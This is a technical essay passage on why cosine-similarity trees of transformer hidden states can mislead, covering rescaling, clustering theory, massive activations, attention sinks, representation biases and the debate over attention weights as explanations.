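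Even the rescaled picture, which rightly puts *a* with *c*, doesn't show that the model uses the two together. Each adds 1 whether or not the other is present. Conversely, a model can combine tokens whose cosine similarity is 0. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying one's hidden state by a query matrix and the other's by a key matrix, then taking the dot product of the results. For the perpendicular states (1, 0) and (0, 1), a query matrix that changes nothing and a key matrix that swaps the two coordinates give the first token a score of 0 for itself and 1 for the other. Softmax then puts 73% of the first token's attention on the other token.

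### How far normalisation limits rescaling

Real transformers contain normalisation layers, which make free rescaling harder. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. A simpler variant only divides the vector by its overall size and applies the gain.

If a layer scaled *a*, *b* and *c* to length 1 before the readout, their second coordinates would be 0.10, −0.10 and 0.71 without the division by 10, and 0.71, −0.71 and 0.995 with it. The division would then change the outputs. More generally, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) proves that rescaling the coordinates before scaling to length 1 gives the same result as rescaling them afterwards only if the rescaling multiplies every coordinate by the same number. Such a rescaling doesn't affect cosines.

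The protection depends on where the analyst takes the vectors. In GPT-2, every layer normalises the hidden state before using it, so one can't simply stretch single coordinates of that state and undo the change in the later weights. In BERT and RoBERTa, each layer ends with normalisation, which applies the gain after the division. This makes little difference in the inner layers, because a skip connection (which adds a layer's input, unchanged, to its output) carries the vector into the next normalisation.

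In a RoBERTa classifier, the last layer's output goes only to the classification head, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix. If we multiply a coordinate's layer-norm gain and shift by 10 and divide the head's weights for that coordinate by 10, every prediction stays the same but the cosines between the tokens change. Fu draws the sentiment model's trees from this layer.

After normalisation, *a* and *b* from the first half of the example still have a cosine of 0.98 and outputs of opposite sign, though the outputs are now small. For vectors of length 1 and a readout with weight vector *w*, two outputs can differ by at most ‖*w*‖√(2(1 − cosine)), which is about 0.2‖*w*‖ here. With ‖*w*‖ = 50, the scores for *a* and *b* could be about 5 and −5, which a standard two-class readout turns into probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. A cosine close enough to 1 guarantees similar outputs from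 such a readout, but how close it must be depends on the size of the weights, which the picture doesn't show.

### Cosines that training leaves open

The cosines in a trained model may still have meaning, but the predictions alone don't determine them, so any meaning they have must come from how the model was trained. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024), Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus worked out what training does in a simple case, the linear models behind some recommender systems.

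Such a model starts from a table *X* that records which users consumed which items, and approximates it by *XAB*ᵀ, where each row of *B* is the vector for one item. Multiplying the columns of *A* by any non-zero numbers and dividing the columns of *B* by the same numbers leaves every recommendation unchanged. If training penalizes large weights in the product *AB*ᵀ, all choices of these numbers are equally good. If it instead penalizes large values in the user vectors *XA* and the item vectors *B* separately, there is only one solution, apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines.

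With the first penalty and full-size vectors, one permitted choice of scale makes every item perpendicular to every other, so each item is similar only to itself. Another gives quite different similarities but the same recommendations. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. With the first penalty, three reasonable choices of scale produced very different maps of item similarities. The second penalty gives a unique answer, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether it is the best one.

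Their proofs cover only linear models. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, because training usually combines several kinds of regularisation, which may differ between layers. They suggest training on cosine similarity directly, and say layer normalisation may help.

Bouhsine accepts the result but thinks cosine similarity is wrongly blamed for it. On this view, the mistake is to compare directions that training never constrained, and the remedy is to normalise the vectors inside the training objective. Normalising them after training is too late, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected the directions. Bouhsine lists deep networks among the cases where the warning holds.

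Bouhsine's proof that normalised training completely removes the freedom to rescale coordinates has a gap. Multiplying the first coordinate by √1.8 and the second by √0.2 preserves the length of the unit vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) but changes their cosine from 0 to 0.8. This requires a special arrangement, and no such rescaling exists when there are many vectors in general position, so the practical advice seems sound.

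The advice is of limited help for Fu's trees. The two embedding models belong to a family that usually learns by comparing normalised vectors, but each of those vectors typically represents a whole text. This training does not directly constrain the angles between the word vectors within a single review. A few coordinates often dominate hidden states, as the first one does in the example. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a way to check whether cosine is reliable for a given encoder.

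### The same distances, different groups

Even if the distances mean something, the groups depend on the linkage rule. For example, if four tokens lie on a line at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3, every linkage rule first merges the tokens at 0 and 1, the closest pair. Under single linkage, which uses the closest members, the token at 2.1 is 1.1 from that cluster and 1.2 from the token at 3.3, so it joins the cluster. Under complete linkage, which uses the farthest members, it is 2.1 from the cluster and still 1.2 from the token at 3.3, so it joins that token instead.

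| Linkage | Second merge | Cut into two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 2.1 joins {0, 1}, at 1.1 | {0, 1, 2.1} and {3.3} |
| Complete | 2.1 joins 3.3, at 1.2 | {0, 1} and {2.1, 3.3} |

Average and Ward linkage agree with complete linkage here. The model's behavior is the same in both rows. A hundred tokens with slowly widening gaps would increase the contrast, since single linkage would chain the first ninety-nine together and leave the last one alone.

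The single-linkage result is also sensitive to small changes. If the last token moves from 3.3 to 3.15, it is closer to 2.1 than 2.1 is to 1, and a cut into two gives the same groups as complete linkage. The merge distances change much less, from 1, 1.1 and 1.2 to 1, 1.05 and 1.1. A reader can see from the heights in the tree that a small change could alter the grouping.

When all vectors have length 1, the choice between cosine and Euclidean distance matters less than the choice of linkage. Half the squared Euclidean distance then equals 1 minus the cosine, so pairs of vectors have the same order under both distances. Single and complete linkage merge clusters based only on that order, so each method produces the same tree with either distance, except for the heights of the merges.

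Could a better rule remove the arbitrariness? Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considers any rule that takes the distances between two or more points and returns one partition, a division of the points into clusters. He proves that no such rule meets all three of these conditions:

- *Scale-invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the clusters.
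- *Richness*: every possible partition is the result for some set of distances.
- *Consistency*: shrinking distances within clusters and stretching distances between clusters doesn't change the clusters.

With two points there is only one distance. Under scale-invariance its size can't matter, so the rule always joins the points or always separates them, and richness fails. For more points, suppose a rule satisfies scale-invariance and consistency and can return both a coarse partition and a finer one that splits some of its clusters. Let the distances be tiny within fine clusters, medium between fine clusters that share a coarse cluster, and huge between coarse clusters. By consistency, the rule must return the coarse partition if the medium distances are small enough, and the fine one if they are large enough. But multiplying all the distances by one number can turn the first case into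 the second, and under scale-invariance this can't change the answer, so no such rule can return both partitions.

Kleinberg uses single linkage with three stopping rules to show that any two of the conditions are compatible. Stopping at a fixed number of clusters violates only richness. Stopping at a fixed distance, as in the cuts at 0.35 and 0.42 for the film sentence, violates only scale-invariance.

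Stopping the merging at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency. With tokens at 0, 2 and 4 and a cut at 40% of the largest distance, the limit is 1.6 and all three stay separate. If the last token moves from 4 to 10, the limit rises to 4 and the first two merge, although neither has moved. In a picture of a sentence, a class token far from all the words could make words merge in the same way.

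HyperABSA chooses its cut using only the relative sizes of the merge distances, so it is scale-invariant. It can also return a fine partition for one set of distances and a coarser version of that partition for another. By Kleinberg's argument, a scale-invariant method that can do this must sometimes violate consistency.

I wouldn't make too much of this theorem, because its consistency requirement is debatable. If three tokens in a cluster of six are pulled tightly together in one place and the other three in another, all the distances that changed may have shrunk. Consistency then requires a single cluster, but most people would now see two. The theorem also doesn't apply to a tree that hasn't been cut into clusters. Kleinberg notes that Jardine and Sibson had found a set of conditions that only a hierarchical version of single linkage satisfies, though he says one of them more or less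 assumes the result. The theorem doesn't involve a model or its output either. It gives a reason to ask how an analyst chose the cut, but it doesn't show that clusters are useless.

### Clusters that attention produces anyway

Attention can also make token vectors similar for reasons that have little to do with the task. An attention head outputs weighted averages, and repeated averaging brings values closer together. If two tokens have the values 0 and 1, and each gives a weight of 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other, the values become 0.4 and 0.6 after one round of averaging and 0.48 and 0.52 after two.

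In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that real attention can converge much faster than this. Let *r* measure how far the token vectors are from all being equal. In a network made only of attention layers, each layer reduces *r* to at most *C·r*³, where *C* depends on the size of the weights, the number of heads and the dimension of the queries and keys. If *C* = 1 and *r* starts at 0.5, then *r* is at most 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two and about 0.000000007 after three. Convergence speeds up because more similar vectors lead to more similar attention weights, which mix the vectors more thoroughly. Dong et al. call the result rank collapse because the matrix of token vectors ends up with identical rows.

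The theorem guarantees collapse only for small enough *C* and *r*, and it leaves out skip connections and multi-layer perceptrons, which every ordinary transformer has. Skip connections can prevent collapse entirely because they pass the original differences through unchanged. Multi-layer perceptrons can slow it down, while layer normalisation doesn't help. When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the token vectors collapsed rapidly in all three, which doesn't happen with the connections in place. They caution that removing the connections gives the perceptrons inputs unlike those in training.

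Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, kept the skip connections and found several clusters instead of one. They treat tokens as particles and depth as time. The vector *x*ᵢ of token *i* moves according to

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = Σⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ *V x*ⱼ,

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the attention weight of token *i* on token *j* and *V* is the value matrix, which transforms a vector before it enters the average. As time goes to infinity, the shape of the result depends on *V*:

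- If *V* is the identity matrix, and the query and key matrices satisfy a positivity condition, the suitably rescaled tokens almost always gather at the corners of a convex shape with far fewer corners than there are tokens.
- If *V* has a single largest eigenvalue and it is positive, which the paper says is closer to trained models, the rescaled tokens approach at most three parallel hyperplanes, again under a condition on the queries and keys.
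- If *V* is minus the identity, and the query and key matrices combine to the identity, all tokens shrink to zero.

In the second case, a "cluster" is a set of tokens on the same hyperplane, which differs from the clusters a dendrogram shows. These tokens have the same value along one direction but can be far apart in all the others, so cosine similarity might not group them.

These results don't involve labels, a readout or a training objective. The clusters depend on the starting vectors and the weights, and one of the paper's illustrations uses random query and value matrices. So clusters of token vectors are weak evidence that a model has learned to group words for its task. The clusters may still affect the output, since later layers compute with these vectors, but the theorems don't show whether they do.

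The theory also differs greatly from real models. Geshkovski and colleagues assume unlimited depth, one attention head, the same weights in every layer and no feed-forward layers (multi-layer perceptrons). They replace layer normalisation with a mathematical rescaling. One real model, ALBERT, does share weights across layers, and the group's simulations suggest that clustering also occurs in more complex designs. But a model with twelve layers may stop long before it reaches any limit.

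Mathematicians have since restored some of the missing parts. The follow-up work cited in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) includes papers on layer normalisation and on causal masks, which let a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. This theory can explain why tokens might cluster in general, but it is much less useful for determining whether "not" and "good" share a cluster in one review because the classification depends on it.

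### Bracket languages and single parts of a model

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied a task simple enough for them to characterise the solutions mathematically. They call a method myopic if it examines one part of a model in isolation, such as an attention pattern or a weight matrix. The task is to continue a string of several types of brackets, where "[()]" is valid, "([)]" isn't, and brackets may nest only to a fixed depth. The natural method is to keep a stack of open brackets and close the most recent one first, so one might expect an attention head to put its weight on the last unmatched opening bracket.

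The proof concerns two-layer transformers in which the first layer passes only the type and depth of each bracket to the second. Under some technical conditions, such a model can predict perfectly at every length only if the contributions of matching brackets cancel in the second layer's sum. A string can contain any number of completed pairs that don't affect what comes next. If each pair added even a small amount to the sum, enough pairs would outweigh everything else, and the model could no longer identify the bracket that is still open.

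Because value vectors can cancel each other, many different attention patterns can work, including uniform attention without information about positions. In the string "([]", for example, suppose the value vector for "]" is the negative of the one for "[". An equal average over all positions then contains only the contributions of "(" and a start marker, from which the feed-forward layer can determine that "(" is open. The attention weights are all equal, so a reader can't see this computation in them. In practice, models with uniform attention reached more than 99% accuracy.

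The condition has an awkward consequence for pictures based on similarity. In a perfect model of this kind, once layer normalisation has subtracted the mean, the value vectors of a matching pair point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. A clustering of these vectors would put the two brackets as far apart as possible, although the model uses them together. (A clustering of the hidden states themselves could look different.)

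Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training still favours stack-like attention patterns by training small two-layer models with one attention head on strings shorter than 28 brackets. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy on similar strings, but most of their attention patterns weren't stack-like, and the patterns changed with the random starting weights. Across 40 starts, the average squared difference between two models' patterns on a test string was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. When the researchers fixed the first layer to supply only each bracket's type and depth, using one particular encoding, the difference fell to 0.24, so how much the patterns vary between models depends a good deal on the architecture.

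Weight matrices have a similar problem. Wen and colleagues proved that, given any two smaller transformers, one can almost certainly closely approximate each of them by setting some weights to zero in a large enough transformer with random weights. For any weight matrix in the large model, one can choose the two pruned versions so that this matrix is identical in both. An analyst who studied only that matrix couldn't tell which of two quite different functions the pruned model computes. This proves that such models exist but doesn't show that training tends to produce them.

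A picture of one layer's hidden states is myopic in the same sense, because it omits the weights that act on them. Simplifying the vectors inside attention carries a related risk. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) replaced these vectors with cluster centres. The simplified model matched the original well on familiar bracket structures but less well on new ones.

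Wen and colleagues say that their results don't contradict work that traces whole circuits through a model. Their experiments include a measure that tracks performance, which compares the trace left by a matching pair of brackets with the total signal at the last position. Computing it requires the embeddings, the attention scores and the value matrix. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, models with larger traces were less accurate. Training the models to give the same predictions with and without extra completed pairs reduced the traces and improved accuracy on these strings.

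## What measurements of hidden states show about similarity

In the last section's example, one large coordinate determined the cosine similarity of three invented vectors but had no effect on the output. Trained language models contain coordinates much like it, and several groups have measured how much these coordinates affect similarity and the model's predictions.

### A few coordinates supply most of the cosine

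Ethayarajh reported in 2019 that random words tend to have very similar hidden states in models such as BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2's last layer, the hidden states of almost any two words have a cosine similarity close to 1. The vectors lie in a narrow cone, so a cosine of 0.8 between "not" and "good" might be lower than that of a random pair.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the cone to a few coordinates. The cosine of two vectors *u* and *v* is a sum with one term for each coordinate, *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖). To find each coordinate's contribution to the average cosine, they averaged its term over 500,000 random pairs from an 85,000-token sample of Wikipedia. They did this for four models whose hidden states have 768 coordinates. If all coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the average.

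They also removed the coordinates that contributed most, recomputed the cosines and compared them with the originals. The last two columns of the table give *r*², which is 1 if the remaining coordinates reproduce the pattern of similar and dissimilar pairs perfectly and 0 if the two sets of cosines are uncorrelated. All figures are for the last layer.

| Model | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three | *r*² without the top one | *r*² without the top three |
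|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT | 0.370 | 69% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet | 0.884 | 97% | 98% | 0.03 | 0.02 |

In Word2Vec and GloVe, two older models that give each word one fixed vector, no coordinate supplies more than about a tenth of the average cosine, and *r*² stays above 0.95 without the top three. (The paper also gives results without the top five. For the transformers they match the top-three results to three decimals in every layer, which is probably a mistake.)

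A large coordinate distorts the tree less if it is the same for every token. Suppose every vector has a 10 in one coordinate, and the rest of each vector has length 1. If the remaining parts of two vectors have cosine *s*, the full vectors have cosine (100 + *s*)/101. Pairs with *s* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.2 then have cosines of 0.998 and 0.992. All the similarities are close to 1, but their order is unchanged and the tree keeps its shape. GPT-2's top coordinate behaves somewhat like this, since it supplies 76% of the average cosine but removing it leaves an *r*² of 0.82. The next two coordinates have more influence on which pairs come out as similar.

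These coordinates respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between two tokens that come first in their texts is above 0.99, whatever the tokens are. For tokens in other positions, the average is 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa.

Fu claims that the class token merges last because it represents a root cause. However, RoBERTa's class token is always in the first position, and that alone could make its vector unusual. A good control would be to place ordinary words first, without a class token in front of them.

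HyperABSA's main experiments also use RoBERTa. Neither Fu nor Kashyap and colleagues adjust for the dominant coordinates. Scaling vectors to length 1, as HyperABSA does, doesn't change the proportions between coordinates, and Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance. Timkey and van Schijndel's percentages come from the original RoBERTa and from pairs drawn across a corpus, so they may not hold exactly within one review in a fine-tuned classifier. Anyone with the classifier could recompute them in a few minutes.

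### Whether those coordinates affect the predictions

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the dominant coordinates also dominate the model's behaviour. They set one coordinate at a time to zero for every token and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. They averaged the divergence over 10,000 predictions and repeated the test in each of the last four layers.

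In the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate the cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between coordinates' effect on the cosine and their effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Zeroing a dominant coordinate often changed predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, but the effect was far from proportional to its share of the cosine.

In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08. Such a large value may still have little effect on the model's output because softmax depends only on differences between scores. If the coordinate adds roughly the same amount to every word's score, the addition cancels out.

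Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising the vectors before comparing them, by subtracting each coordinate's mean over a corpus and dividing by its standard deviation. This also undoes any arbitrary stretching of single coordinates, but not the more general mixing of coordinates described in the last section.

They tested standardising on four sets of human ratings of word similarity, covering 4,577 word pairs. It brought the cosines closer to the ratings in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. The last layers, which earlier work had found to match human judgements poorly, now matched them about as well as the middle layers or better. Subtracting the mean alone wasn't enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because one to three coordinates there vary too much between tokens.

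Agreement with human ratings, however, is a test of plausibility. Standardising gives every coordinate the same spread whether or not the readout uses it. In the last section's example, the vectors were (10, 1), (10, −1) and (1, 1), and only the second coordinate affected the output. Before standardising, (10, 1) had a higher cosine with (10, −1), which has the opposite effect, than with (1, 1), which has the same effect. After standardising with the mean and standard deviation of these three vectors, both cosines are −0.32, which is an improvement but still doesn't distinguish the vector with the same effect from the one with the opposite effect.

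### Very large activations in newer models

Larger models released since GPT-2 and BERT (2018–2019) have individual values, or activations, that stand out far more. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, the median is about 0.2 and the largest value is about 2,600. Of the roughly 40,000 values for a short sentence, at most four are massive.

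Extremely large hidden-state values always occur in the same few coordinates, on tokens that contribute little to the meaning of the text. In LLaMA2-7B, these tokens are the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has such values. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also appear on words such as "and" and "of".

Massive activations differ from outlier features, an older term for coordinates with large values for many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these coordinates had massive activations. In a picture, a coordinate that is large for all tokens can make them all look similar, whereas a huge value on one token should separate that token from the rest.

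Two tokens with massive activations can also look almost identical. The four largest values at one layer of LLaMA2-7B are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, spread over two coordinates. Suppose the first two values belong to the first word of a text and the last two to its first full stop, with matching signs. Since 2,622/1,547 and 802/477 are both about 1.7, the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine above 0.99. A tree drawn from this layer would then join these two tokens at almost zero distance, whatever the text was about.

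To test whether the model relies on these values, Sun and colleagues changed them at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
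|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no damage. The models therefore depend heavily on large values in these places, but hardly on how the values vary from one text to another. Sun and colleagues compare these large values to the constant *b* in *y* = *Wx* + *b*.

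When such a constant causes a grouping, the model relies on the values behind the group in the sense that its output would collapse without them. But the group doesn't show how the model handled this particular sentence. A test that only set those values to zero would make the group look like a very good explanation. Replacing them with their averages, or with values from another text, would reveal the problem.

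This result is compatible with Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that removing dominant coordinates from GPT-2 and XLNet had little effect, because the two studies intervened at different depths. Timkey and van Schijndel worked in the last four layers, and their clearest results are from the last one. Sun and colleagues intervened at layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 of LLaMA2-13B, where nearly all the later layers still have to use the values.

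Once massive activations appear, attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them, which Xiao and colleagues (2023) named attention sinks. *House of Cards* (2024) explains that the query vectors of other tokens tend to have positive cosine similarity with the sinks' key vectors and negative similarity with the remaining keys. Softmax then turns a modest difference in scores into a large difference in weight. If one token scores 1 and ten others each score −4, the first receives 94% of the attention.

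Recent work finds the same pattern in newer models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), which mainly studies the Llama and Qwen families, reports that massive activations appear only in intermediate layers. Normalisation then turns the hidden states of the affected tokens into sparse, nearly constant vectors, so the next attention layer receives nearly the same input from them whatever the text. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces massive activations to a single coordinate in the input to one multi-layer perceptron. Once that coordinate passes a threshold, the perceptron's output contains massive activations, so one number can determine whether a token ends up far from all the others.

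Researchers disagree about whether sinks are useful. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) looks for ways to reduce their harmful influence, but cites work by Ruscio and colleagues that treats them as structural anchors for the model. Either way, models don't have to store constants like this. When Sun and colleagues trained models with extra key and value vectors that could serve as constants, the massive activations didn't develop. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) measured the largest hidden-state norms and the largest single coordinates in Pythia-410M and a model with about a billion parameters. Both were smaller in versions with gated attention, where a learned gate scales the attention output.

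The effect of massive activations on a picture therefore depends on the model and the layer. They shrink in the last few layers, so a last-layer tree like Fu's may avoid most of the effect. A tree from the middle of the same model may mostly show which tokens have massive activations.

### What a vector labelled with a word contains

Labeling each leaf of the tree with a single token is a separate problem, because attention mixes information from other positions into that token's hidden state. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, using 408 examples averaging 58 tokens each.

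They first tested whether the original token could be recovered from its hidden state. For each layer, they trained a linear map from hidden states back to the model's input vectors, then chose the nearest input vector in the same example. This recovered 93% of the tokens even from the last layer, so the hidden states retain at least enough information about a word's identity to pick it out from a few dozen candidates.

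Without a learned map, the hidden states stayed close to their own input vectors up to about layer 4, after which the recovery rate fell steadily. A dendrogram also compares the raw vectors without a learned map, and information about the word may have only a small influence on the distances between them.

They then measured how much each input token contributes to a hidden state. For each token, they computed how strongly a small change in its input vector would affect the hidden state, and divided that by the total for all tokens. The median given here is the median, across all hidden states, of the share contributed by the hidden state's own token.

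| After layer | Median share of the position's own token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% |
| 6 | 14.4% |
| 12 | 10.7% |

With 58 tokens, an equal share would be 1.7%, so a position's own token still contributes much more than a typical other token. It is always the largest contributor in the first three layers, but another token contributes more in 18% of cases by layer 6 and in 30% of cases in the last two layers.

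These shares measure sensitivity to very small changes, not the amount of information. A token with a 10% share can still be easy to recover, as the first experiment shows.

Brunner and colleagues also found that a word's nearest neighbours in the sentence contribute most to its hidden state throughout the model, although more distant words gain influence in later layers. The hidden states of adjacent words, such as "cleaned" and "up" in Fu's trees, therefore draw on much of the same context.

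Labels can also mislead in image models, whose tokens are patches of the image. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in many vision transformers, on patches that differ from image to image. Darcet and colleagues had proposed in 2023 to give these models extra tokens called registers, and suggested that registers gather information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues found that registers hold values that don't depend on the image, and think they act as constants, like massive activations. If a patch takes on either role, readers can learn little about what is visible there from a picture that groups it with other patches.

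### Strong signals and weak ones

Even after an analyst has removed the constants and labelled the positions carefully, the remaining similarities can misrepresent what the model computes. A model may store some information it uses in large differences between vectors and other information it uses in small ones.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this by training networks on tasks they had designed. In the simplest experiment, a small network receives 32 zeros and ones and must give two separate answers. The easy answer is the value of one input, and the hard one is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. The trained network gets both answers right every time, including on inputs held back from training.

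*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up written mainly for neuroscientists, reports that the easy answer explains over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer and the hard answer around 5%. On a two-dimensional map of the main directions of variation, the inputs form two clear clusters, one for each value of the easy answer. The hard answer is not visible on the map, so an analyst who saw nothing else would conclude that the network does something very simple.

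For a yes-or-no property that is true half the time, the distance between the average vectors for "yes" and "no" is proportional to the square root of the variation the property explains. The easy answer explains ten times as much variation as the hard one, so its two averages are about 3.2 (√10) times as far apart. A clustering procedure based on these distances will tend to split the inputs by the easy answer first. It may never split them by the hard answer, because the variation that neither answer explains is several times larger than the hard answer's 5%.

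The network nonetheless relies on both signals. For each signal, Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the average vectors for "yes" and "no", then added or subtracted multiples of it. Moving along the easy direction could change every easy answer without affecting any hard ones. Moving along the hard direction changed every hard answer and left the easy ones alone, except when the move was extremely large. The hard answers also changed after much smaller moves, even though the hard direction matters less for similarity.

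Negation is structured like the hard task. "Good" is positive and "bad" is negative, but "not" reverses them, so neither the adjective nor the presence of "not" determines the sentiment on its own. A review classifier might handle the combination perfectly while its vectors mainly reflect something easier, such as whether a word is an adjective. This is an analogy, since the experiment compared whole inputs instead of the words of one sentence. But it shows that a missing "not good" cluster wouldn't be good evidence that the classifier ignores negation.

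Lampinen and colleagues identify two main reasons why easy features explain more of the variation in hidden states than complicated ones. Networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the variation. There are also more ways to compute a complicated feature, which can spread its signal over several patterns. When the researchers trained the network on the hard task first and counted all the patterns of relevant inputs, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variation than equally difficult features present in half of them, although the network learned both.

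The pattern is less simple in transformers. The group trained transformers on artificial English sentences to output properties such as the sentence structure, the main subject and whether the sentiment was positive, neutral or negative. Sentence structure explained the most variation in the last layer of the encoder, the part that processes the sentence, but the identities of particular nouns explained the most just before the output. A picture of one part of the model could therefore look organised by grammar and a picture of another by nouns, even though the model outputs all the properties.

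Models don't always represent easy features more strongly than hard ones. In one image task, ResNets, a common type of image model, represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) also came to represent the hard feature slightly more strongly. So a reader can't correct a token-grouping picture simply by assuming that it leaves out the hard features.

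There is also some evidence that strong signals often do matter. Lampinen and colleagues cite concurrent work by Fel and colleagues on ResNets trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Simpler features tended to be more important to these models' decisions, though complex features also contributed. The artificial tasks were designed to make the easy and hard features equally important, which ordinary training data may seldom do.

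The 2025 follow-up considers whether "bias" is the right word, since the differences in strength reflect real differences between the computations and affect how the network behaves. It accepts this point but argues that the usual analyses still give researchers a biased view of what the network computes. According to the paper, these analyses remain useful because the easy features they find do influence the output, but they can mislead researchers who assume they have found every feature.

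A different similarity measure is unlikely to solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues got similar results with cosine distance when they compared networks with each other. Ignoring signal strength altogether would be worse, because most directions in a hidden layer can be noise. In the two-answer network, at most two directions in the last hidden layer can affect the output.

The follow-up uses homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme case. The intermediate values look meaningless without the key, yet the computation gives the right answer. This proves that a system can compute with information that no simple grouping of its internal values would reveal. However, there is no reason to expect trained networks to hide their computations this way, and the method is too slow for many practical uses.

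Experiments that change the vectors can miss weaker signals too, because researchers usually choose what to change with the same methods that favour strong signals. If altering a cluster changes the prediction, the cluster matters, but a weaker signal that matters just as much may remain undiscovered. A strong intervention can also overwhelm the other signals and make the cluster look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues recommend first describing the system's behaviour thoroughly. For a review classifier, this means finding out which combinations of words change the label before looking for those combinations in the hidden states.

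## The dispute over attention weights as explanations

An analyst computes cosine similarities after a model has run. Attention weights look like better evidence, because the model computes them itself and uses them to produce its output. They are also easy to read, because each is a share of a total. In 2019 several groups tested whether the words with high weights are the ones that determine a prediction, and they disagreed about what the results meant.

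Most of these experiments used a simpler design than a transformer. A BiLSTM, a network that processes a text forwards and backwards, produces a hidden state *h*ₜ for each word. A single attention layer gives each word a weight αₜ, and the classifier receives only the weighted average Σ αₜ*h*ₜ. Because each word has one weight, researchers can easily colour the words of a review by weight and present the result as an explanation.

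### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both conditions on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

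They compared the weights with two other measures. The gradient measure is how fast the output changes when a word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out measure is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

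The table shows average τ for some of the datasets. Where two figures appear, each is for one of the two classes the model can predict. The "averaging" model is a simpler network that transforms each word separately before attention.

| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging model | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
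| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The attention layer works the same way in both models, so the BiLSTM probably causes the poor agreement. Each of its hidden states can mix information from the whole text, and Brunner and colleagues found similar mixing in BERT.

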